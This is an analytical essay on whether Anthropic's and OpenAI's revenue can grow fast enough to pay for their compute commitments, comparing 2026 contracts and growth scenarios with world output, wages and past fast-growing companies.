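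Industry totals are also a poor guide to how any one company will do. J.P. Morgan Asset Management points out that some companies could do extremely well even if the average return is poor, and that some will lose money even if it is good.

### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

In its amended prospectus, filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and lease agreements, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. The last column is derived from the schedule in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

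| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

About half the total is due after 2030. Given the lengths of the leases, much of the money due in the 2040s is probably for power and buildings, and Anthropic would have to pay separately for the chips.

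The total has grown from the $542–567 billion that Forlini counted in the first version of the prospectus, two weeks before the amendment. Around 30 September Anthropic had begun signing leases under a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the sites and power and run the data centres for it. Rent under those leases comes to $125.2 billion over five years, which may explain part of the increase. Forlini also puts the SpaceX agreements at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, above the $84.5 billion that Dina reported.

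Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in compute costs through the end of 2030. Over four and a quarter years, that averages $106 billion a year, about 2.7 times the rate at which it was spending on compute in the third quarter and 31% more than its October revenue run rate of $81 billion. If 55% of revenue is available for compute, Anthropic would need revenue to average $193 billion a year.

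The next table starts from sales of $81 billion a year and shows the steady growth that would produce enough revenue over the whole period. The last column gives the same figure for the first 12 months alone.

| Share of revenue for compute | Average yearly revenue needed | Growth factor needed to the end of 2030 | Pace of sales at the end of 2030 | Growth factor needed to cover the first 12 months |
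|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $266 billion | 1.6× | $620 billion | 4.1× |
| 55% | $193 billion | 1.4× | $380 billion | 2.4× |
| 70% | $152 billion | 1.3× | $255 billion | 1.5× |

Growth of 1.3× to 1.6× a year is slow for Anthropic, whose run rate rose ninefold in 2025 and ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026. The first year is much harder to pay for, because payments start at $71 billion and sales have had no time to grow. At a 55% share, Anthropic would have to more than double its sales by October 2027 to pay that year's commitments out of revenue.

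Anthropic doesn't have to pay for its compute from revenue alone, because it has savings. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in October, and Anthropic raised another $81 billion in November by selling shares to the public, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. If sales stayed at their October pace, 55% of revenue would cover about $45 billion of the first year's payments, and savings would easily cover the other $26 billion. If Anthropic spent all $212 billion of its savings by the end of 2030, revenue growth of about 11% a year would be enough to cover the whole payment schedule.

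That calculation tests solvency and would make a poor business plan, because it leaves nothing for compute beyond the signed contracts. In the third quarter alone, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of extra short-term capacity. The calculation also assumes that other costs stay in proportion to revenue. Still, it is broadly consistent with Dario Amodei's account of the company's approach in December 2025. According to EconoTimes, he said that Anthropic plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand is weak.

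The investment research firm 22V Research used announced deals to estimate Anthropic's computing capacity in *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026). Its estimate rises from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade, which is growth of 1.7× to 2× a year, depending on when the decade's last deals start. The signed payments imply slower growth in spending, about 1.5× a year from the third quarter's level. Cheaper compute could explain the difference, or 22V's total may include capacity that Anthropic has announced without a firm obligation to pay.

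### OpenAI's target for 2030

OpenAI has changed its compute plans several times. It cut planned spending from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion through 2030, with a revenue target of $280 billion for that year, as The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* recounts. In July 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported an increase of a quarter, to $750 billion. In a presentation prepared the same month, OpenAI put spending on computing power and infrastructure at $856 billion and raised the revenue target to $350 billion. At face value, planned spending rose by 43% from the $600 billion plan and the revenue target rose by 25%. Stan cautions that the $600 billion covered only "compute", so part of the rise in spending may come from a wider definition.

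The presentation puts 2026 revenue at $36 billion. To reach $350 billion in 2030, revenue would have to grow 9.7-fold, or about 1.77× a year. The old target of $280 billion needed 1.67× a year. Both rates are well below a doubling, and far below the 3.5× that OpenAI achieved in 2025.

OpenAI's plan requires advertising revenue to grow faster than that average. The Next Web reports that OpenAI expected advertising to bring in $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, which requires growth of 2.5× a year for four years. Under the $280 billion target, all other revenue would then need to grow by only 1.5× a year. But August's advertising run rate was about $1 billion, so even the $2.5 billion expected for 2026 looks too high.

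Meeting the target would not pay for the compute either. *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (Bao 鲍, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times' report on the presentation, adds that OpenAI expected about $840 billion of total revenue from 2026 to 2030, and that compute and infrastructure would take $856 billion, or 102% of it. OpenAI also expected to use up $278 billion of cash over those five years. If it paid for all the compute itself, the revenue and cash together would leave about $262 billion for staff, marketing and everything else. With partners financing much of the construction, its other costs could be higher than that.

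To fund $856 billion of compute from its own sales, OpenAI would have to grow much faster than it plans to:

| | Growth factor, 2026 to 2030 | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target | 1.8× | $350 billion |
| 70% of revenue pays for all the compute | 2.1× | $650 billion |
| 55% of revenue pays for all the compute | 2.2× | $870 billion |

OpenAI doesn't need to meet that standard if investors will cover the shortfall until its revenue catches up. Whether that happens by 2030 depends on how its compute spending is spread over the years. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If spending then grew by the same percentage each year, for a total of $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, the 2030 bill would be about $366 billion, more than that year's revenue. If OpenAI instead spread the remaining spending equally from 2027 to 2030, the 2030 bill would be about $200 billion,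 or 58% of revenue, which is close to what Anthropic can afford now. OpenAI presumably expects something closer to equal spending, since it forecasts a profit by 2030.

OpenAI would also have to grow faster in 2027 than the averages suggest. Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months before and 20% less than it had hoped. A fourth quarter at that pace would bring 2026 revenue to $34.9 billion, close to the $35 billion OpenAI forecast in October. But it forecasts $105 billion for 2027, and its run rate would have to grow about 3.8× during the year to bring in that much. After that, growth of 1.5× a year would be enough to reach $350 billion.

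OpenAI can still cut its $856 billion plan, as it cut the $1.4 trillion one, but contracts are harder to cut. Its largest known agreement is with Oracle, for $300 billion over five years. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, warned colleagues that the company could struggle to fund future compute agreements unless revenue grows faster.

### Paying for old orders or placing ever larger ones

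Anthropic's commitments to 2030 are far larger than its current sales, but far smaller than what it would spend if its compute bill kept growing at the recent rate. In the third quarter the bill ran at about $40 billion a year, nearly five times its level a year earlier. If the bill grew by 4× a year, Anthropic would spend a total of $452 billion by about October 2028 and roughly $10 trillion by the end of 2030.

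A developer's revenue has to grow as fast as its compute spending to keep compute from taking a larger share of it. If compute spending grows by a factor of h each year and revenue by a factor of g, the share of revenue spent on compute is multiplied by h ÷ g each year. If compute spending quadruples and revenue triples, Anthropic's 59% becomes 79% after one year and 105% after two. So if h stays near 4, g must too, and Anthropic would need more than $1.1 trillion a year of revenue by late 2028 to keep compute at 55% of revenue. Revenue growth of 1.4× a year pays for the contracts only if Anthropic's compute spending then grows by about 1.5× a year instead of 4× or 5×.

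OpenAI's plan includes the same slowdown. According to Sarah Friar's figures, its computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, from about 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If OpenAI's spending also tripled each year from $50 billion, it would use up the $856 billion early in 2029.

The lower growth rates are less reassuring because the commitments keep growing. OpenAI's planned spending rose by more than 40% between February and July 2026, and Anthropic signed most of its contracts within about a year. A developer could pass the test for its existing orders every year and still be in trouble if it places larger orders each time. But it decides on each order separately and can see its recent sales when it does.

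### Ed Zitron's case against the buildout

Ed Zitron argues that revenue will never be high enough to pay for the compute. In *AI is slowing down* (2026), he writes that spending on the data centres and compute contracts now planned makes no sense without more than $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030. A heading in the same essay gives the figure as $3 trillion or more.

His calculation starts with the cost of building data centres. In a passage that the forum user humanspiral (2026) reproduces, he cites an estimate from the research firm Sightline Climate that developers have planned 190 gigawatts of capacity, and a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that each gigawatt costs $80–100 billion. He puts the total at $9.5–15 trillion, which would fit a cost of $50–80 billion per gigawatt. Multiplying his own inputs gives $15.2–19 trillion, so the error understates his case. Spread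 over five years, his total is $1.9–3 trillion a year, close to the revenue figures in the essay even before running costs or profit.

These numbers are not extreme. Bain has no evident wish to see AI fail, and its latest requirement is at least twice as large.

Zitron's best argument is that data centre owners can't wait until around 2030, when developers and their backers often say profits will arrive. In IT Brew's *'Complete hogwash'*, he says that new data centres will open within six to 12 months, with more the year after, and that their owners need customers who can pay from the start. He estimates that the companies selling AI compute need at least $200 billion a year of revenue to make sense. OpenAI and Anthropic together were spending about $90 billion a year on compute in late 2026. If a chip with a five-year life sits unused for its first two years, its owner loses two-fifths of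 the time it could earn revenue, even if demand booms later.

The $2 trillion requirement assumes that all 190 gigawatts are built. J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted about 125 gigawatts of data centres worldwide, of which only about 20 could handle AI work, so the plans amount to more than nine times the existing AI capacity. Shortages of power and equipment will delay many of those projects, and the revenue requirement would fall if fewer were built. That should reassure lenders somewhat, but it is much less reassuring for a cloud company with a half-built data centre.

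AI can also bring in revenue that developers don't report as AI revenue. Meta pays for its data centres mainly out of advertising, and if better models make its advertisements more effective, its advertising sales rise. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, lists Meta's revenue as $201 billion in 2025, up 22%, and $117 billion in the first half of 2026, up 30%. AI may not have caused this growth, but a calculation that counts only sales of AI models would miss any part that it did cause.

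Zitron's claims about OpenAI's finances are weaker. He wrote that the company would burn at least $852 billion by the end of 2030 and would need at least another $250 billion of funding before the end of 2026. OpenAI was then projecting that it would burn about $305 billion, and $852 billion is much closer to its planned spending on compute before subtracting any revenue. Bao reports that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March could last until 2028. With less than a month of 2026 left, OpenAI has raised far less than $250 billion and has not run out of money, though Landymore reports that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

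Not all of Zitron's critics think he is wrong about a bubble. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* likens the situation he describes to the dot-com boom, when the internet proved as important as people hoped but investors still lost most of the money they had put into overvalued companies. It says it is good that someone is making the case, but that Zitron should make it better. Luu's list of failed predictions is a reason to check Zitron's figures, but it doesn't show whether the data centres will find customers.

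OpenAI's plan averages $171 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, and Anthropic's commitments average $106 billion. On paper, the two together exceed the $200 billion a year that Zitron says the sellers of compute need. Anthropic can pay its part with modest revenue growth. OpenAI's part is larger, and until its revenue catches up, it depends each year on investors who are willing to put in more money.

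## What would tripling or quadrupling revenue every year for a decade require?

Anthropic's revenue must grow about 1.4× a year to pay for its signed contracts, and OpenAI's must grow about 1.8× a year to meet its 2030 target. Both companies' revenues have recently grown much faster. If their combined revenue tripled every year for another decade, it would become about 59,000 times as large, and if it quadrupled every year, about a million times as large. With tripling, it would exceed the world economy's present annual output in a little over six years.

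### Ten years of compounding

Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, and OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. Together they come to about $130 billion.

That total mixes Anthropic's gross figure with OpenAI's net one. It would be about $125 billion if both figures were net and $150 billion if both were gross. If revenue triples every year, starting from the higher total means reaching any given level only about two months sooner.

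The table shows the combined run rate in trillions of dollars under four growth factors.

| Autumn | 1.5× a year | 2× a year | 3× a year | 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2027 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 2028 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| 2030 | 0.66 | 2.1 | 10.5 | 33 |
| 2031 | 0.99 | 4.2 | 32 | 133 |
| 2032 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 95 | 532 |
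| 2033 | 2.2 | 17 | 284 | 2,130 |
| 2034 | 3.3 | 33 | 853 | 8,520 |
| 2035 | 5.0 | 67 | 2,559 | 34,079 |
| 2036 | 7.5 | 133 | 7,676 | 136,315 |

Differences in the annual growth factor compound. A factor of 3 is twice a factor of 1.5, so from the same starting revenue, it leads to 2^10, or 1,024, times as much annual revenue after ten years. Even the slowest path in the table ends at $7.5 trillion a year.

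### When revenue would pass the largest company, all wages and world output

The number of years it takes to reach a given level of revenue is

years = ln(level ÷ $130 billion) ÷ ln(growth factor).

World output will be about $128 trillion in 2026, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The two developers' run rate is about a thousandth of that.

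For comparison, Amazon and Walmart, the largest companies by sales, each take in a little over $700 billion a year. The world spends roughly $1.4 trillion a year on software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, listed US technology companies together had $2.4 trillion of sales last year, and Anthropic was likely to tell investors that its potential market exceeds $30 trillion. Workers worldwide, including the self-employed, earn about half of world output, or roughly $65 trillion a year.

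| Level of yearly revenue | Amount | Years at 1.5× | Years at 2× | Years at 3× | Years at 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest company's sales | $0.7 trillion | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| All software spending | $1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Sales of all listed US technology companies | $2.4 trillion | 7.2 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's estimate of its market | $30 trillion | 13.4 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
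| All pay for work | $65 trillion | 15.3 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| World output | $128 trillion | 17.0 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

If revenue tripled every year, the developers would go from matching the largest company to matching the world economy in less than five years.

World output will also have grown by then. *$150 Trillion Global Economy (2030)* (2026) calculates that output must rise by 4.86% a year in dollars, including inflation, to go from $118.4 trillion in 2025 to $150 trillion in 2030. That is close to the recent pace of about 4.6% a year from 2021 to 2025, based on World Bank figures in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). If output grows by 5% a year, revenue catches up with it after 5.2 years at 4×, 6.6 years at 3× and 10.7 years at 2×. Allowing for output growth makes a large difference only to the 1.5× path, which goes from 17 years to about 19.

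In an August Epoch AI newsletter that carries its authors' personal views, You and Bye made a similar calculation. They found that frontier AI revenue, starting from about $100 billion and tripling every year, would reach the size of the current world economy in about six years. They treated tripling as roughly tenfold growth every two years, which is slightly too fast. Exact tripling would take about six and a half years.

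They called this "not really a reasonable forecast" but offered it as a way to judge how fast revenue is growing now. They wrote that either growth will slow within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

### Counting the decade from 2023

A claim that AI revenue will triple every year for a decade implies much less future growth if the decade has already begun. OpenAI reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023. By the start of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $2.1 billion, according to You and Bye.

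| Starting point | After ten triplings | After ten quadruplings |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in 2023 (OpenAI alone) | $59 trillion in 2033 | $1,049 trillion in 2033 |
| $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 (both) | $124 trillion in 2034 | $2,202 trillion in 2034 |
| $130 billion in autumn 2026 (both) | $7,676 trillion in 2036 | $136,315 trillion in 2036 |

Revenue of $1 billion in 2023 would have grown to $27 billion by 2026 if it had tripled every year, or to $64 billion if it had quadrupled. The two developers are ahead of both, at $130 billion, so they would need to grow 2.4× a year for the next seven years to complete the decade of tripling, or 3.6× a year to complete the decade of quadrupling.

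Even the easier target, $59 trillion, would be about a third of world output in 2033 if that output grows by 5% a year.

### Can revenue exceed world output?

In principle it can, because revenue and output measure different things. GDP is the sum of the value each producer adds, plus product taxes minus subsidies. Suppose a developer sells a law firm $100 of model access, which the firm uses to provide $300 of advice to a family. The two businesses report $400 of sales, but GDP includes only $300, because the price of the advice already includes the $100 the firm paid for the model.

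For one industry's sales to exceed the whole world's output, however, much of the money would have to go round in a circle. Developers can sell AI to chip designers, data-centre builders and power companies, which then include its cost in the price of the compute they sell back. If a share s of developers' sales goes to their own suppliers in this way, the rest must come from other customers, who cannot spend more than the economy produces. Roughly, then,

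revenue ≤ world output ÷ (1 − s).

If developers paid half of their revenue to suppliers, that revenue could reach twice world output. But if world output grew by 5% a year, ten triplings would bring revenue to about 37 times world output in 2036, and developers would have to pay about 97% of it to their suppliers.

World output could also grow faster. The IMF forecast that it would grow by 3.1% in 2026 after inflation, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). To match $7,676 trillion of AI revenue in 2036, world output would have to grow by about 50% a year in dollars for a decade. To match revenue that quadrupled every year, it would have to double every year. Inflation could account for some of that growth, but it would also raise the cost of chips and power.

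The size of the economy would start to limit revenue growth well before revenue reached it. If output grows by 5% a year, the world economy will be about $7 trillion larger in 2030 than in 2029. AI revenue, in its fourth year of tripling, would rise by about the same amount. In the fifth year it would rise by $21 trillion, while output rose by only $8 trillion. From then on, economic growth would have to speed up greatly or customers would have to move trillions of dollars a year to AI from other expenses, the largest of which is wages.

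### Revenue for each unit of compute

Developers need compute to serve customers, so revenue growth can be split into three parts:

revenue = total compute × share used for inference × revenue per unit of inference compute.

If total compute triples in a year and revenue grows tenfold, the product of the other two parts must rise 3.3-fold. If revenue only triples, their product can stay the same. If revenue quadruples each year while compute triples, their product must rise by a third each year, or 18-fold over a decade.

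Anthropic has recently managed increases of this size. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12.3 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on compute was nearly five times as large, so it earned about 2.5 times as much per dollar spent on compute. Revenue per unit of computing probably rose by less than that, because a dollar usually buys more computing each year.

A developer can raise revenue quickly by using a larger share of its compute to serve customers, but the gain is limited. Epoch AI estimates that about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went on inference. Raising that to 100% would multiply revenue by 2.5 if prices held and customers wanted all the extra capacity. That is less than a single year of tripling, and it would leave the company no compute to develop its next model.

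Revenue per unit of inference compute depends on how many tokens a chip can produce and on the price of each token. More efficient software increases the number of tokens, but competition can force developers to pass the saving on to customers. If a developer produces three times as many tokens on the same chips and the price falls by two-thirds, revenue per chip doesn't change. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, it needed to sell five times as many tokens to earn the same revenue from the model.

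Developers can charge more for better models if competitors have nothing as good. But rivals are catching up in several parts of the market. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google's Neon model has been taking market share since its release in late November, and that Amazon's first open model, Ergo, has been well received. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's share of its market could come under pressure as companies adopt specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems.

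Competition also makes it unlikely that a developer could triple its revenue for long while its compute grew slowly. The payments in Anthropic's signed contracts rise by about 1.5× a year. If revenue tripled each year and the company bought no other compute, revenue per dollar of compute would double every year, from $1.70 in the third quarter of 2026 to about $13.60 three years later. Compute would then take only 7% of revenue, and a rival could offer similar models at a fraction of the price and still make money. So several more years of tripling would probably require compute to grow at close to 3× a year.

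### Limits from chips and power

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each had about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity. 22V Research's estimate for Anthropic implies that its capacity will grow 1.7× to 2× a year for the rest of the decade. If each watt also yields 40% more computing every year, Anthropic's total compute would grow 2.4× to 2.8× a year. Its revenue could then triple each year if revenue per unit of compute rose 7% to 26% a year, which seems possible for a few years given Anthropic's recent results.

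Continuing for a decade is much harder. If the two developers' compute tripled every year and efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, their power use would grow about 2.1× a year. By the end of 2030 they would need around 180 gigawatts, nearly as much as the 200 gigawatts that Bain projected for all the world's computing demand that year. By the end of 2035 they would need about 8,000 gigawatts, more than twice the average rate at which the world uses electricity today.

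Faster improvements in chips would reduce these figures, and developers could earn more from each unit of compute. Taking over chips that other companies now use would help only briefly. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking over the rest would multiply their compute by only about 5.5, which is less than two triplings.

### How much work AI would have to do

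To bring in trillions of dollars, AI would probably have to do much of the work that employers now pay people to do, though people might also buy it for entertainment or for tasks that nobody does today. The table compares revenue with the total that workers worldwide are now paid, about $65 trillion, assuming for simplicity that all revenue comes from work people are now paid to do.

| Years of tripling | Run rate | Share of paid work if AI costs the same as people | Share if AI costs a quarter as much |
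|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2027) | $0.39 trillion | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 2 (2028) | $1.2 trillion | 1.8% | 7% |
| 3 (2029) | $3.5 trillion | 5% | 22% |
| 4 (2030) | $10.5 trillion | 16% | 65% |
| 5 (2031) | $32 trillion | 49% | 194% |

The last column matters because customers have little reason to replace an employee with AI that costs the same. AI that did all of today's paid work at a quarter of the cost of human labour would bring in about $16 trillion a year. Revenue that tripled every year would pass that figure in about four and a half years. For revenue to keep growing after that, developers would need to charge more or sell AI for far more work than people are paid to do now.

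Revenue of $3.5 trillion after three more years would be about 50% more than the combined sales of all listed US technology companies. A billion people paying $20 a month for today's consumer subscriptions would bring in only $240 billion a year.

Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, could bring in much more but probably not enough. If the world has 30 million professional programmers and each costs an employer $50,000 a year on average, their total cost is $1.5 trillion. Even if AI developers collected all of that, they would need another $2 trillion. AI would also have to become a large expense in fields such as accounting, law, customer support and engineering. This could happen without AI replacing most of the people in those jobs, especially if it let companies offer services they could not afford before.

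A run rate of $32 trillion after five more years would be about the size of the US economy, which Voronoi puts at $32.64 trillion. It would also slightly exceed the $30 trillion market that Anthropic was likely to present to investors, so the two companies would have to capture all of it, leaving nothing for Google or anyone else.

Brunicki told Fortune that Anthropic could define that market as the value of all the human labour its systems might replace, in fields such as law, accounting and engineering. A seller usually collects only part of that value. In 2019, Uber claimed a potential market of $6 trillion, based on the total distance people travel, and its yearly revenue is still only around 1% of that. SpaceX put its market at $28.5 trillion before it listed, but the estimate has not supported its share price, according to The Next Web.

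AI would therefore have to do most office work by 2031, at prices not far below what people now earn for it. If prices were much lower, AI would also have to do a great deal of physical work, which would require many capable robots, or do far more office work than people do today.

Ten more years of this growth would bring revenue to $7,676 trillion, 60 times today's world output. Even if AI replaced every worker and developers collected all of today's wages, that would provide less than 1% of this revenue. The economy would have to produce vastly more than it does now, with AI doing nearly all the work, including building the factories, power stations and chips that it runs on.

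### The case for automation on that scale

Those who expect AI to transform the economy point out that labour limits growth today. A company can build another factory in a year or two, but it can't quickly create thousands of skilled workers to run it. If AI could do the work instead, the workforce would grow as fast as chips could be built, at first by people and eventually by machines. Higher output would pay for more chips, which would raise output further.

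GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, represents this process in steps:

1. Investors choose how much of the world's output to spend on chips and on research into better chips and algorithms.
2. That spending determines effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as the number and speed of chips.
3. As developers train AI with more effective compute, it can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
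4. AI does those tasks alongside people, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

Under GATE's standard assumptions, economic growth rises to tens of per cent a year as automation spreads. This result depends heavily on how much effective compute it takes to automate a given share of the world's work, which nobody knows. GATE is therefore better evidence that such growth is possible if AI can automate most tasks than that it will happen by a particular date.

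Recent revenue growth gives this view some support. You and Bye suggest that sales jumped when coding agents became good enough around the end of 2025, much as they had after ChatGPT's launch. Further jumps could follow if AI becomes able to manage large projects or automate office work outside programming. If each advance creates a new group of customers, total revenue can keep growing even after one product saturates its market. More revenue also pays for more compute, which helps developers make the next advance.

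The loop would speed up if AI systems could improve their own successors, which Mowshowitz calls the core of Anthropic's business plan. Developers would then need fewer researchers and perhaps less time between advances, but they would still need chips for experiments.

Even very fast economic growth would not sustain ten more years of tripling. Economists often call growth "explosive" when output rises by 30% or more a year. At 30% a year from 2026, world output would reach about $1,765 trillion in 2036, less than a quarter of the $7,676 trillion in revenue that tripling requires. Revenue would pass world output after about eight years instead of six and a half.

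A simple equation shows why:

AI revenue = world output × AI revenue as a share of world output.

The share is now about 0.1%. Leaving aside sales that circle back to suppliers, it can triple a little over six times before it reaches 100%. After that, revenue could keep tripling every year only if output did too, which means output would double about every seven and a half months. At the 3.1% growth that the IMF forecast for 2026, output would double about every 23 years.

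### The case for saturation

Most new products grow fastest while few people have them, then slow down as the remaining customers become harder to find. Frontier AI could follow the same pattern, according to You and Bye. Developers would use up the easier technical improvements, the customers who benefit most would already have bought, and revenue growth would fall from 3× a year to 2×, then 1.5×, and finally the 1.2× to 1.3× of today's mature technology companies.

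| Growth from autumn 2026 | Run rate in autumn 2036 |
|---|---|
| 3×, 2× and 1.5×, then 1.25× a year | $5.6 trillion |
| 2× and 1.5×, then 1.25× a year | $2.3 trillion |

On these paths, AI would still become one of the world's largest industries. Revenue on the first path grows by a factor of about 1.46 a year on average over the decade, slightly below the lowest rate in the compounding table. It would be more than twice the present sales of all listed US technology companies, but less than 3% of world output if output grows by 5% a year. So even if growth saturates, revenue could be very large, and Anthropic could pay for the compute it has signed for.

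Wider adoption could also keep revenue rising for some time after models stopped improving. You and Bye think that if combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving then. Many companies take years to change how they work, so they would still be finding uses for existing models. But the benefit of wider adoption fades after a few years, whereas better models can keep creating new uses.

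There is also a reason why even very capable AI might not produce explosive growth. Suppose AI does a share f of all the work for almost nothing, people do the rest, and every product needs both in fixed proportions. If everyone moves to the work that AI can't do, output rises by a factor of at most

1 ÷ (1 − f).

Output can rise 2.5-fold if AI does 60% of the work, and tenfold if it does 90%. For world output to rise 60-fold, enough to match revenue after ten triplings, AI would have to do more than 98%. A few tasks that AI cannot do, or that laws or customers reserve for people, could therefore limit growth across the whole economy. Companies can often redesign products to avoid a bottleneck, so the limit is less strict than the formula implies, but it is still a strong argument against extrapolating from AI's success in programming.

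Automation could also spread widely without making developers rich, if competition keeps AI cheap. Suppose AI does work for $5,000 that used to cost $100,000. The customer saves $95,000, and the developer receives only $5,000. Spending on that work would return to $100,000 only if the lower price led customers to buy 20 times as much of it. That might happen with software, but it is less likely with tax returns, since most people need only one a year.

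## Has any company kept up such growth, and is AI revenue slowing?

In 2025 Epoch AI looked for a company that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue in three years, and found none. A company that tripled its revenue every year would take just over two years. Anthropic may now do it within three, since its run rate rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in the first ten months of 2026. But growth at Anthropic and OpenAI slowed in the second half of the year. Their combined recognised revenue rose 75% in the second quarter and 48% in the third, and will probably rise 21–35% in the fourth.

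### Seven companies that went from $10 billion to $100 billion

Epoch AI searched the past fifty years for US companies whose revenue grew from about $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and found seven. It had no complete database, so it asked three AI models for candidates and spot-checked their answers by hand. It excluded growth that came mainly from mergers, and focused on the United States to reduce the effect of differences between countries in politics, market access and capital. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was the only foreign company that stood out.

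| Company | Years from $10 billion to $100 billion | Average growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5 | 1.58× |
| Tesla, Meta | 7 | 1.39× |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 | 1.33× |
| Walmart | 9 | 1.29× |
| Google | 10 | 1.26× |

The growth factors assume that revenue rose exactly tenfold. The median for the seven US companies is about 1.3× a year, which makes revenue 14 times as large in a decade. To triple its revenue every year for ten years, a company would need almost five tenfold rises like theirs in a row, each taking about two years.

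Seven companies are a small sample, and a search that relies on chatbots can miss cases. The list contains only successes, so a typical company with $10 billion of revenue grows by much less than 1.3×. Epoch AI also found four US companies whose revenue had grown from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years: Google, Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. By 2025 only Google had reached $100 billion, and the other three had not passed $40 billion.

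Averages over seven or eight years hide how unevenly companies grow. Nearly all of Nvidia's growth came in two years, when its revenue slightly more than doubled each year, starting from about $28 billion. The study found only two other companies whose revenue had more than doubled in a year from over $10 billion. Gilead Sciences' revenue rose from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere's rose from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022, when gas prices jumped. Both companies' revenue levelled off and then fell over the next two years.

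OpenAI is about to join that list as its fastest-growing company. Its revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025 and should be about $35 billion in 2026, 2.7 times as much. Anthropic started 2026 below the $10 billion threshold and has grown faster still. Willison (2026) recounts that in April, when Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei looked for an earlier company of that size that had grown as fast without buying others, and found none in any industry or period. If Anthropic's sales start 2027 at October's pace and grow by a factor of 1.5 during the year, it would take in $100 billion that year, up from $4.6 billion in 2025.

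So the growth of earlier companies was a poor guide to how fast a frontier developer could grow from $10 billion in revenue, though it may be a better guide from here on. Nvidia was the largest company in the study to double its revenue in a year, starting from roughly $60 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic together are already at twice that.

### The growth record since 2023

The table gives run rates, which are higher than recognised revenue while sales are growing. The combined figures up to August 2026 come from You and Bye.

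| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2 billion | about $0.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $5.5–6 billion | about $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $21.4 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | about $50 billion | $81 billion | about $130 billion |

The combined run rate grew 3.1× in 2024, 4.6× in 2025 and 3.5× in roughly the first seven months of 2026. The table's last two rows are not quite comparable because OpenAI's $40 billion probably included its partners' share of sales, while its $50 billion does not. Growth between August and the autumn was therefore probably faster than the table shows.

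OpenAI's revenue growth slowed after 2023. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) tested whether the company's run rate had grown at a constant rate or changed rate once. The test required a single change to fit the data much better than a constant rate, and it did. The run rate grew 13.8× a year from March to December 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and 3.2× a year from then until August 2025.

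Anthropic's growth also seemed to slow, but then sped up again. The company put its run rate at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion that August. The run rate took the rest of the year to reach $9 billion, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. A few slow months have therefore been followed by record growth at Anthropic and a lasting slowdown at the other company.

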